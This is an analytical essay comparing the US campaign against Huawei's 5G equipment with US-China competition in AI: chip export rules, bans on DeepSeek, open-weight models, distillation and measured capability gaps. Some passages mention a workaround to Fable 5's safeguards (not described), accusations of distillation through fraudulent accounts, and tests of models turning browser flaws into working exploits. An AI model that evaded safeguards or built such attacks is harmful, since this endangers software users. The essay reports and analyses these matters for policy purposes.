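In January 2020 Britain let Huawei supply part of its 5G networks, although American officials had urged it not to for more than a year. Operators had to keep Huawei out of the core and limit it to 35 per cent of the base-station network by 2023. British security experts thought they could manage the risk with those limits.

Six months later the UK government ordered Huawei out altogether. *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* gives new American sanctions as the reason. The US had just cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around parts that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not trust. Domestic politics probably mattered too, since 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March. But the timing supports the official account, because American warnings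 had not persuaded the government to exclude Huawei, and it did so soon after the US used its control over chips.

Ministers were less strict with full-fibre broadband operators, giving them up to two years to stop buying from Huawei because an immediate ban could have left them with a single supplier.

Ethiopia had far fewer options. In 2006 its network could serve 1.2 million mobile users, and the government refused to give up its telecom monopoly. That November it signed an agreement with ZTE that *Media Development with Chinese Characteristics* (Gagliardone, 2014) calls the largest telecommunications agreement in African history. ZTE, backed by China Development Bank, offered a $1.5 billion loan, repayable over thirteen years, and added $0.4 billion for engineering. The first phase was to link the thirteen largest cities by fibre-optic cable within a year. Later phases were to provide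 capacity for 20 million mobile users.

Elsewhere in Africa, coverage had usually grown after governments let private companies compete. Gagliardone argues that Chinese money allowed Ethiopia to expand access while keeping its telecom monopoly. According to Sharma, Ethiopia's mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the country had awarded huge contracts without competition and now depended on ZTE.

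In 2013 Ethiopia's state operator, Ethio Telecom, split its next expansion between Huawei, which got seven zones, and ZTE, which got six. Each vendor offered $800 million in credit. Sharma presents the split as Ethiopia's way of recovering its bargaining power, but a second Chinese vendor was not enough. AidData's *Huawei provides $800 million, China Eximbank-backed supplier's credit* reports that ZTE demanded another $150 million to replace the old network in Addis Ababa. Ethiopia ended its agreement with ZTE in April 2014 and approached Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia did not reply. Ericsson offered to build four zones for $550 million, on ten years' credit at 7.5 per cent interest. When ZTE heard about the talks, it agreed to do the extra work within the original price. It signed for the remaining two zones hours before Ericsson signed for its four.

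Huawei's loan began at about 1.9 per cent. On $550 million, that would mean about $11 million of interest in the first year, compared with $41 million at Ericsson's opening rate. Ericsson improved its terms, but they remained worse than ZTE's. Huawei's loan had a variable rate, however, which had risen to 7.26 per cent in September 2024, according to Ethiopia's records. The two sides also had to move the final repayment from 2026 to 2030.

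Ethiopia did not always side with China. In 2021 it sold a mobile licence for $850 million to a group led by Kenya's Safaricom, turning down $600 million from South Africa's MTN, which had backing from a Chinese state fund. The South China Morning Post reported that some observers called the auction a proxy war between the United States and China. Ethiopia rejected that description, and the higher bid is enough to explain its choice.

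Georgetown Security Studies Review likewise attributes Kenya's choice of Chinese suppliers to time pressure rather than political loyalty. Kenyan politicians wanted something to show voters before the next election. Chinese lenders and contractors arrived together, while American agencies required feasibility studies, tenders and compliance checks one after another.

Malaysia bought 5G equipment from both Western and Chinese suppliers. In 2021, a state company chose Ericsson for the country's first 5G network. American and European diplomats later warned against giving Huawei a part in a second network, but in 2025 the operator building it, U Mobile, chose Huawei and ZTE. Malaysia could then compare two sets of prices without having to exclude either side.

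Many countries outside the rich democracies also kept buying from China. Rhodium Group estimates that Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G RAN sales outside China and the G7 since 2018, a period that covers most of the American campaign against them. Rhodium expects countries outside both China and a group of American partners wider than the G7 to have 3.3 billion 5G subscriptions by 2030, more than China and those partners combined. India, the most populous of these countries, has been moving towards other suppliers.

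### The Clean Network and what predicted a ban

The first Trump administration tried to build a coalition against Chinese equipment. In April 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced a programme to protect 5G traffic at American diplomatic sites. In August he expanded it into the Clean Network, which also covered app stores, apps, cloud services and undersea cables, according to Fidler of the Council on Foreign Relations. *Expanded Clean Network initiative safeguards data*, a US government account, put its membership at 53 countries and territories and 180 operators by late November. Pompeo said they represented two-thirds of the world economy.

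Those numbers overstate what the campaign achieved, because a government could join without banning Huawei. *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) used news reports to classify the policies of 70 of the world's larger economies in October 2021. Only six had a full ban: Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden. Another 23 had considerable restrictions or operators that had chosen other vendors, 23 were open to Huawei, and 18 were using it without apparent restrictions.

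Christie and colleagues then tested three explanations for countries' policies: the threat they saw from China, their dependence on the United States for defence, and their trade with either power. Dependence on the United States predicted policy best. The table shows the likelihoods they calculated for the two extreme policies.

| Country's relationship with the United States | Unrestricted use of Huawei | Full ban |
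|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 41% | 2% |
| Alliance | 20% | 6% |
| Fewest American troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most American troops | 5% | 25% |
| No arms imports from America | 31% | 4% |
| Largest share of arms imports from America | 8% | 18% |

Trade with the United States had no detectable effect on how open countries were to Huawei. Countries that imported more from China were somewhat more open, but neither exports to China nor distance from Beijing had a clear effect.

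These results don't prove that hosting American troops causes countries to ban Huawei. Countries with larger economies also tended to reject Huawei, and Christie and colleagues tested economic size and troop numbers in separate models, so some of the apparent effect of troops may come from economic size. Their second-strictest category also includes countries whose operators simply gave contracts to Ericsson or Nokia. One of these is Malaysia, where the operator U Mobile hired Huawei four years later.

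Some countries changed policy soon after the count. Türk Telekom agreed in March 2022 to develop 5G with Huawei, and Canada announced a ban on Huawei that May. South Korea hosts one of the largest American garrisons in the world but was still open to Huawei in 2021. *Decoupling from China*, a study of three American allies in Asia, also describes South Korea's response as muted compared with that of Australia, which banned Huawei before the United States did.

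Even for the countries with the most American troops, the model's estimated probability of a full ban is only one in four. Anyone using 5G to predict how allies would treat Chinese AI should therefore have expected many partial restrictions and few complete bans.

### The diffusion rule and Malaysia's one-day announcement

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to use access to chips to influence most of the world at once. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups, as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. A few close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them at all. All other countries could buy a limited number.

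Under the rule, a country in the middle group could receive chips equivalent to 50,000 Nvidia H100s between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. A company there could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Large American cloud providers could exceed the national limits if they met strict security standards, but could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

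Most data centres need far fewer than 50,000 such chips, so the limits would not have affected most buyers. But India was likely to reach its limit quickly, and both India and Israel complained about being in the middle group, which also included Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to keep the three groups but promote more partners to the top one. It warned that tighter limits would eventually give Chinese suppliers an opportunity, and that abolishing the limits would make it easier to smuggle chips to China.

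The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology without a licence. It soon removed the words "anywhere in the world", but buyers had already seen them.

Within a week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, with 3,000 of the chips installed by 2026. Sharma reports that the government retracted the announcement within a day, under American pressure. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Malaysia had been able to ignore warnings about a second 5G network because it could buy the equipment without endangering its supply of any American products, but its data-centre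 industry depended on Nvidia.

A few weeks later, Sacks warned that Huawei could soon be "everywhere". That same month, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and would sell most of them in China. If Huawei had exported every one, and each had been as good as an H100, they would have filled the three-year limits of four of the more than one hundred countries in the middle group.

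Anyone who compared the two officials' statements in June 2025 could have seen that Huawei would not be everywhere soon, although Sacks was talking about the future and Huawei's output could grow.

### Why Huawei's chips stayed at home

Huawei reportedly looked for partners in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia to take small numbers of Ascend chips. Rhodium Group says these efforts "fizzled" under the threat of an American response. The United States has also made some trade deals conditional on its partners following US export controls, which discourages them from buying Ascend chips.

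This threat works because almost everyone building a large AI data centre wants Nvidia's chips. During the contest over 5G, the United States had no large base-station vendor, so it could not threaten to withhold equipment. Pompeo instead threatened to withhold intelligence, which worried Britain more than it worried Ethiopia. In AI, Washington can threaten to withhold the best chips even from countries that have no military ties with the United States.

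Publicly known events in the United Arab Emirates had already shown this difference before Sacks spoke. Christie and colleagues found that the country was using Huawei's 5G equipment without restrictions in 2021. But in December 2023 the head of G42, the country's leading AI company, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, and the Emirates later negotiated access to large numbers of Nvidia chips.

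The power consumption of Chinese AI chips is also a bigger drawback in Malaysia or Kenya than in China. Rhodium Group suggests that Chinese companies might export chips together with solar panels and other clean-energy equipment, but a large data centre also needs power at night.

*China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that China's semiconductor exports rose by 122 per cent by value in the year to June 2026. This seems to contradict the account above, but the total is very weak evidence about sales of Ascend because it covers every kind of chip, including the cheap ones in cars and appliances and the memory chips whose prices had soared.

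American companies meanwhile had an opportunity to sell AI systems abroad. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in April 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China had 15 per cent. Companies have since announced data-centre projects in India alone that would use nearly 20 gigawatts if all of them are built.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to create the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with diplomatic and financial support from the government. These packages resemble the Chinese offers that Ethiopia and Kenya found convenient. But in September 2026 Sharma thought American export programmes were still "closer to paper than practice". Nvidia was making more progress by itself, selling chips to governments that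 wanted AI systems under their own control.

In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. China responded the following July with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which nearly thirty countries joined at its launch. *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts see the two groups as rivals.

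Membership in Pax Silica is a poor guide to what a country will buy. By late 2026, its signatories included Argentina, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all of which Christie and colleagues had found using Huawei's 5G equipment without restrictions. A government that used Huawei base stations and signed the American declaration was not necessarily being inconsistent, since it may have wanted both cheap radios and Nvidia chips.

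### Why models were harder to stop

After the government's retraction, a Malaysian company could still download DeepSeek's model and run it on Nvidia chips. The shortage that keeps Huawei from exporting chips doesn't limit the number of copies of a Chinese model, although every user needs a computer to run one.

The United States also has less leverage over a country's use of Chinese open-weight models than over its purchases of Chinese chips. Officials can find out about an order for thousands of Ascend chips from shipping records, suppliers or the data centre's own publicity, but a ministry can download a model without telling anyone and keep using it without the developer's permission. Sharma reports that Malaysians describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control".

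A model is much easier to restrict when its users rely on someone else to run it. Many companies use Chinese models through American cloud services, which the US government can regulate. An order against hosting the models would therefore reach some customers in third countries, especially small customers that can't run a large model themselves. According to Sharma, African governments' projects to build their own AI rely heavily on American clouds and grants.

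### Bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app became popular worldwide in January 2025, and governments reacted within days. Italy's data protection authority blocked it after the company failed to explain adequately what it did with Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems. South Korea, which had been cautious about Huawei, suspended new downloads from February until April.

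These measures mostly covered officials' devices or an app that sent data to China. They did not stop a Korean company from running DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines. In July, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products, which led the government to ban them from state administration. The agency exempted models that people ran locally without contacting the company's servers.

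The American order to remove DeepSeek from Pentagon systems went further, because it covered the models themselves. But Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, and doubts that a general ban on downloading them would be legal.

Britain's order to remove Huawei was much broader than any of the early DeepSeek bans. It required private operators to replace equipment that their customers were using. A comparable order for AI would make Airbnb stop using Qwen in customer service.

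### The dispute over Kimi K3

Pressure for broader restrictions grew in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Independent tests put it within one generation of the best American models. Chip shares fell sharply in the United States and South Korea. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

The Trump administration considered adding Moonshot to the Entity List, making American companies legally liable for hosting Chinese models, and imposing financial sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said were "on the table". More than 230 companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. They had commercial reasons to do so, since people need chips to run free models, and many rent them from a cloud provider. In early September the administration was reportedly still weighing its options.

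The proposals would have different effects. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would restrict what companies may supply to it, but would not by itself stop anyone from downloading its models. Liability for hosting would affect the American clouds and their customers, including those abroad. Sanctions could be a particular problem for large American hosting businesses, because Kimi K3's licence requires them to negotiate an agreement with Moonshot, and American companies generally may not do business with a sanctioned firm. A Kenyan university that had already saved a copy would still have it under any of these measures.

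Losing American hosts could still be expensive for Moonshot, whose revenue from selling access to its models had reportedly tripled after the release of K3. Restrictions could therefore weaken the company that trains the next model while doing little to remove the current one from use. The sanctions on Huawei, by contrast, could affect 5G equipment already in use, because operators needed years of spare parts and updates for it.

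### When Anthropic switched off Fable 5

American officials had long warned that China might shut off Huawei's networks in a crisis. But in June 2026, foreign customers suddenly lost access to an American AI product because of a decision in Washington.

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos model, with heavy restrictions on dangerous uses. Within days, someone found a way around them. Tan reports that the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic shut down Fable for all users, including Americans. The government eased the limits on Fable after new safeguards were in place, but in July Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations.

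Rhodium Group found that the shutdown provoked a backlash from companies and middle powers, and renewed calls for AI that no foreign government could withdraw. This is good evidence that buyers worried about access, but weaker evidence that they changed suppliers, because complaining is much easier than rebuilding an application and Fable soon became available again. The shutdown also had a security reason that many foreign governments might have accepted if it had applied to their own companies.

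Still, replacing Claude with another closed American model would not have removed the risk, since the US government could restrict that model too. An open-weight model would have removed it, but the best ones were Chinese. A decision meant to keep a dangerous capability out of foreign hands therefore also gave foreign buyers a reason to consider Chinese models. Buyers willing to accept a less capable model could avoid both countries by choosing a European one, or keep an American open-weight model as a backup.

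### Beijing considers limits of its own

China may not remain the more dependable source. Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. Tan links the talks to Beijing's concern that others could use models like Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. Regulators also discussed who should be allowed to invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

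Ten days later President Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai by promising to support open-source models and to offer AI as an "international public good". China also published a plan to promote its open models abroad. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights that month, so no general ban was in force then. In September Sharma still described the limits as something Beijing was reportedly considering.

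Beijing had recently been willing to give up foreign business to keep control of AI. It ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. New rules from 1 July gave officials broad powers to reverse completed deals involving sensitive technology.

If Beijing did restrict new models, foreign users could keep their existing copies but would have to find replacements elsewhere. Huawei's foreign customers never faced quite this problem, because China had good reason to keep selling them base stations. A very capable model, by contrast, could help a foreign government find flaws in China's own systems.

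### Did Huawei fill the gap, and did allies ban Chinese AI?

Sacks forecast that Chinese AI hardware would fill any gap America left. By late 2026 that had not happened outside China, partly because America left no gap. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule before companies had to follow it, and American suppliers kept selling. Supporters of the withdrawal can therefore argue that Sacks's warning helped prevent what he forecast.

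The better explanation is that Huawei did not have enough chips to replace Nvidia in more than a few countries, regardless of the rule. The forecast was more accurate inside China, where Chinese chips replaced many of Nvidia's, but the Chinese government was pushing companies to buy them. If Chinese production reaches the top of Rhodium Group's range of estimates for 2027, Huawei may have more to export, and Rhodium Group expects American threats to work less well once China can supply large projects. The danger Sacks described was at least several years further away than "everywhere" suggested.

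The forecast that allies would exclude Chinese AI was somewhat more accurate. Australia, Taiwan and South Korea, which all rely on the United States for their security, acted against DeepSeek quickly. But they restricted only the app or officials' use of DeepSeek, and companies could still use the model's weights. Christie and colleagues' count of Huawei policies, which found few full bans, was a better basis for forecasting this than Britain's order to remove Huawei equipment.

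Governments may also be less eager to ban AI models because they are easy to replace. In 2020, governments had to decide about Huawei before operators installed thousands more radios that would be expensive to remove. A government that is unsure about Qwen can wait, because its companies could switch to another model later at much lower cost. It has less reason to wait with a Chinese-run data centre or a factory of connected robots, which inspectors could also find as easily as they found Huawei's base stations.

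## The pace of network generations and of AI models

In 2020, Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027, and it could assume that they would still be running 5G networks then. The DeepSeek models that governments restricted in early 2025 were out of date by the end of the year. Products change much faster in AI, so a company's position today is a poor guide to its position in two years.

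### Ten years' notice

The first 3G network opened in 2001, the first LTE networks in 2009 and the first 5G networks in 2019, and the industry is preparing 6G for about 2030. Vendors and operators get long notice of each generation. The ITU settled its targets for 5G in 2017, including a peak download speed of 20 gigabits per second, and 3GPP finished the first 5G specification that December. By then Huawei had been researching 5G for eight years. Vendors that were behind knew what their equipment would have to do, and operators could plan for equipment that nobody had built yet, because every vendor's version would have to work with the same phones.

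No AI developer publishes a specification for its rivals' next models, or even knows exactly what its own will be able to do. Developers can estimate how much extra compute will improve a model's average ability to predict text, but new skills still surprise them. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend. Someone who had extended that trend in March would have expected such a model in about November.

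The ranking of companies changes quickly too. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines scores from many tests, OpenAI's o3 led in May 2025. xAI's Grok 4 passed it in July, by less than the margin of error. OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-5 in August and lost it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. By 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses to compare models over time.

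A forecast in May 2025 that one company would lead in AI would have been wrong within months, although the United States kept its lead throughout. The American lead in AI is also less fragile than the North American lead in telecom equipment was in 1999. Lucent and Nortel declined in the same years, and no North American company replaced them. If OpenAI had a bad year, China would still have to pass Google and Anthropic to take the lead.

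### How many months behind?

Researchers usually express the gap between Chinese and American models as a length of time. If a Chinese model scores 60 in July and an American model first scored 60 in January, the gap is six months.

Epoch AI has used its general index to compare the two countries since 2023. Epoch AI (2026) used it to compare open-weight models with closed ones, and its *Open-weight models* includes a separate estimate for cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs Chinese models on its own servers and keeps some of its test questions secret. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro this way, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, concentrates on hacking.

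| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
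| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | About 3 months |

Some of these estimates differ because they compare different groups of models. Some Chinese models are closed, and some open-weight models are American, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024.

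The measured lag between the same two models also depends on the date used for the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level on 1 September 2026. Moonshot started selling access to its model 52 days after that date and published the weights after 64 days. Raschka's figure for 3 December was 93 days, because his count goes up by one every day until a better open-weight model appears.

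The choice of tests makes the biggest difference to the estimated gap. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI found that it almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on school mathematics competitions, scoring 97 per cent on one of them to GPT-5.5's 100. But on a secret test that asked models to rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

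Developers can prepare models for public tests, either deliberately or by training on web pages that happen to contain the answers. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on seventeen tests and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Estimates of the gap that rely on public tests are therefore probably too low.

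Easy tests also hide differences. CAISI gives each model an ability score, A, and each task a difficulty score, D. The chance that the model completes the task is:

1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

V4 Pro's ability score is 800 and GPT-5.5's is 1,260. The table shows what that difference means for three tasks.

| Difficulty of the task | V4 Pro succeeds | GPT-5.5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 97% | 99.8% |
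| 800 | 50% | 93% |
| 1,260 | 7% | 50% |

A test of easy tasks would make the two models look nearly equal, which is a reason for caution about the 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that figure two weeks before CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind. Converting a percentage difference in scores into months requires knowing how hard the tests were.

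Most estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American models on sale, with no clear trend. These estimates exclude unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories' internal models could be larger or smaller.

The gap in ability between closed and open models can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that rated hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. The study found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were 5.7 months behind. If the best closed model can do a three-hour task, the best open one can do a task of an hour and a half. After another year at the same pace, with open models still 5.7 months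 behind, the figures would be about 13 hours and 6.5 hours.

### What followers can copy

Much technical knowledge in telecom is public. Anyone can download 3GPP's specifications, and a patent owner can charge for an invention but has to describe it publicly. A new vendor mainly lacks experience, such as knowing how to build a radio that survives ten years of rain and heat on a tower, or how to find out why calls keep dropping in one district. Huawei was 22 years old when its LTE network opened in Oslo, in the same month as Ericsson's in Stockholm.

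AI developers keep more of their methods secret than 3GPP's members do, yet followers in AI catch up much faster. Arbel and Tokson describe several ways this happens. Google published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. A company that downloads a model's weights gets a finished product, without the work of building one from a patent.

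Sometimes a follower only needs to know that an idea works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which used extra compute to reason before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days after o1.

Distillation lets a follower learn from a model whose weights are secret. The follower sends the better model many questions, saves the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

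Those exchanges contain little text by the standards of AI training. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. A model has to learn most of what it knows from other sources. But developers use such answers late in training, when a few good examples can teach a model how to plan a long task or recover from a mistake. Learning these skills by trial and error takes a lot of compute, which Chinese developers lack.

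American companies and agencies tried to stop distillation in the months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that the model's improvement disproves the claim that Chinese developers only copy. Moonshot credits its own architectural changes for the success of the earlier K3. The commentary's argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since Moonshot could have used answers it had collected before the crackdown.

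K3 had been much weaker at hacking than at other work. It scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test in July, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense, because American models sold to the public often refuse to write attacks, which leaves fewer examples for a developer training on their answers.

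### AI systems that help build their successors

Unlike Huawei base stations, AI models increasingly help design their own successors. Rhodium Group describes this as an early form of "recursive self-improvement".

A better model could, for example, choose experiments that teach researchers more. Suppose, for illustration, that what a developer learned from a given amount of experimental compute doubled with every three months of progress in its models. A developer whose best model was three months behind would then learn half as much from each experimental chip as the leader, and one eight months behind would learn about a sixth as much. Chinese developers already have far fewer chips. But a laboratory that picks better experiments still has to wait for large training runs to finish.

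### Whether a small lead grows

People who think a lead in AI will compound expect the best model to help build a better one, which then speeds up development again. The simplest form of this argument is weaker than it seems.

If two developers are seven months apart and each gains one point of ability a month, the follower is 7 points behind. Suppose the leader then builds a model that doubles its speed to two points a month. Seven months later, the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up, and doubles its speed too. It is now 14 points behind, but still seven months behind. As long as the follower takes the same path, the gap in months stays the same, however fast both developers go.

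The gap in months changes only if the follower moves through the same levels faster or more slowly than the leader did. Suppose both developers have to gain another 60 points, which takes the leader 30 months.

| Follower's speed at the same level | Time to gain 60 points | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month, like the leader | 30 months | 7 months |
| 1.5 points, because it has fewer chips | 40 months | 17 months |
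| 2.4 points, because it copies the leader | 25 months | 2 months |

The measurements for 2026 look most like the first row. Chinese developers had much less compute, which should have slowed them down, but they could learn from what American companies had already done. The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

They may not continue to do so. If AI does more of the research, laboratories with more chips can run more AI researchers, and China's shortage of chips will hold it back more than it does now. American companies could also keep their best models to themselves. Followers could not then distil those models, and might not even learn what they could do. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it restricted Mythos, although it did so for safety.

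Arbel and Tokson expect any lead to be temporary. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, that progress will eventually depend on hardware and electricity, where China has strengths, and that rivals will catch up once their systems begin to improve themselves. The last point doesn't follow, because self-improvement would stop a rival's lag in months from growing, but the rival would still have to improve faster than the leader did to catch up.

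A lead that stays the same length could also matter more. Seven months was a modest head start when models improved slowly, but if AI makes research several times faster, researchers could make as much progress in seven months as they did in several years before.

### When good enough is enough

Krejsa and colleagues expected cheap, good-enough Chinese AI to spread the way Huawei's equipment had. This reasoning is sensible for mobile networks, where better engineering adds limited value once an operator is satisfied with reliability and coverage.

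Much business use of AI is similar. Sorting complaints or extracting dates from contracts resembles the easy task in the table of success rates, on which V4 Pro succeeds 97 per cent of the time and a much better model hardly improves the result. Rhodium Group finds that more companies are, like Coinbase, keeping frontier models for complicated work. Interconnects describes the same division over time, with closed models continually making more valuable tasks possible and open models then making them much cheaper.

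A customer who can wait half a year therefore seldom needs a frontier model. But models close to the frontier are no longer so cheap. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Claude Opus 5.5. That was seven to nine times what DeepSeek had charged for V3 in May 2025. Huawei kept undercutting its rivals after it had matched their technology, whereas Moonshot matched OpenAI's price.

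Mythos is the best evidence that being at the frontier can matter in itself. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Each model had to turn a flaw into a working attack and was scored by how much control it gained.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on Chrome | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Hacking puzzles | 65.6% | 39.3% |
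| Rewriting programs in another language | 80.1% | 41.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 92.9% | 91.4% |

The two models are almost equal on science questions, so a company that wanted an AI tutor could choose the cheaper one. Security is different because an attacker with a better model may find a flaw that a bank missed, even if the bank's model is excellent by last year's standards. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model.

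Rhodium Group expected China to have a model as capable as Mythos within months. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched Anthropic's June release on three simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried. By then, anyone could download Moonshot's model.

Less capable models can do damage too. Mozilla's repairs to its Firefox browser are often public before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use these repairs to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, on people who had not yet updated. Mythos-level ability matters most for finding unrepaired flaws, but a cheaper model may be enough to exploit flaws whose repairs are already public.

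The forecast that good-enough technology would decide the contest was therefore right about a large share of everyday work, where Chinese models compete well. A company that sorts complaints with a six-month-old model loses almost nothing to a competitor with a newer one. The forecast was wrong about security, and it may also be wrong about AI research. If research efficiency doubled every three months, a developer that designed its next model with a six-month-old one would need four times as much compute to learn the same things as a developer using the latest model.
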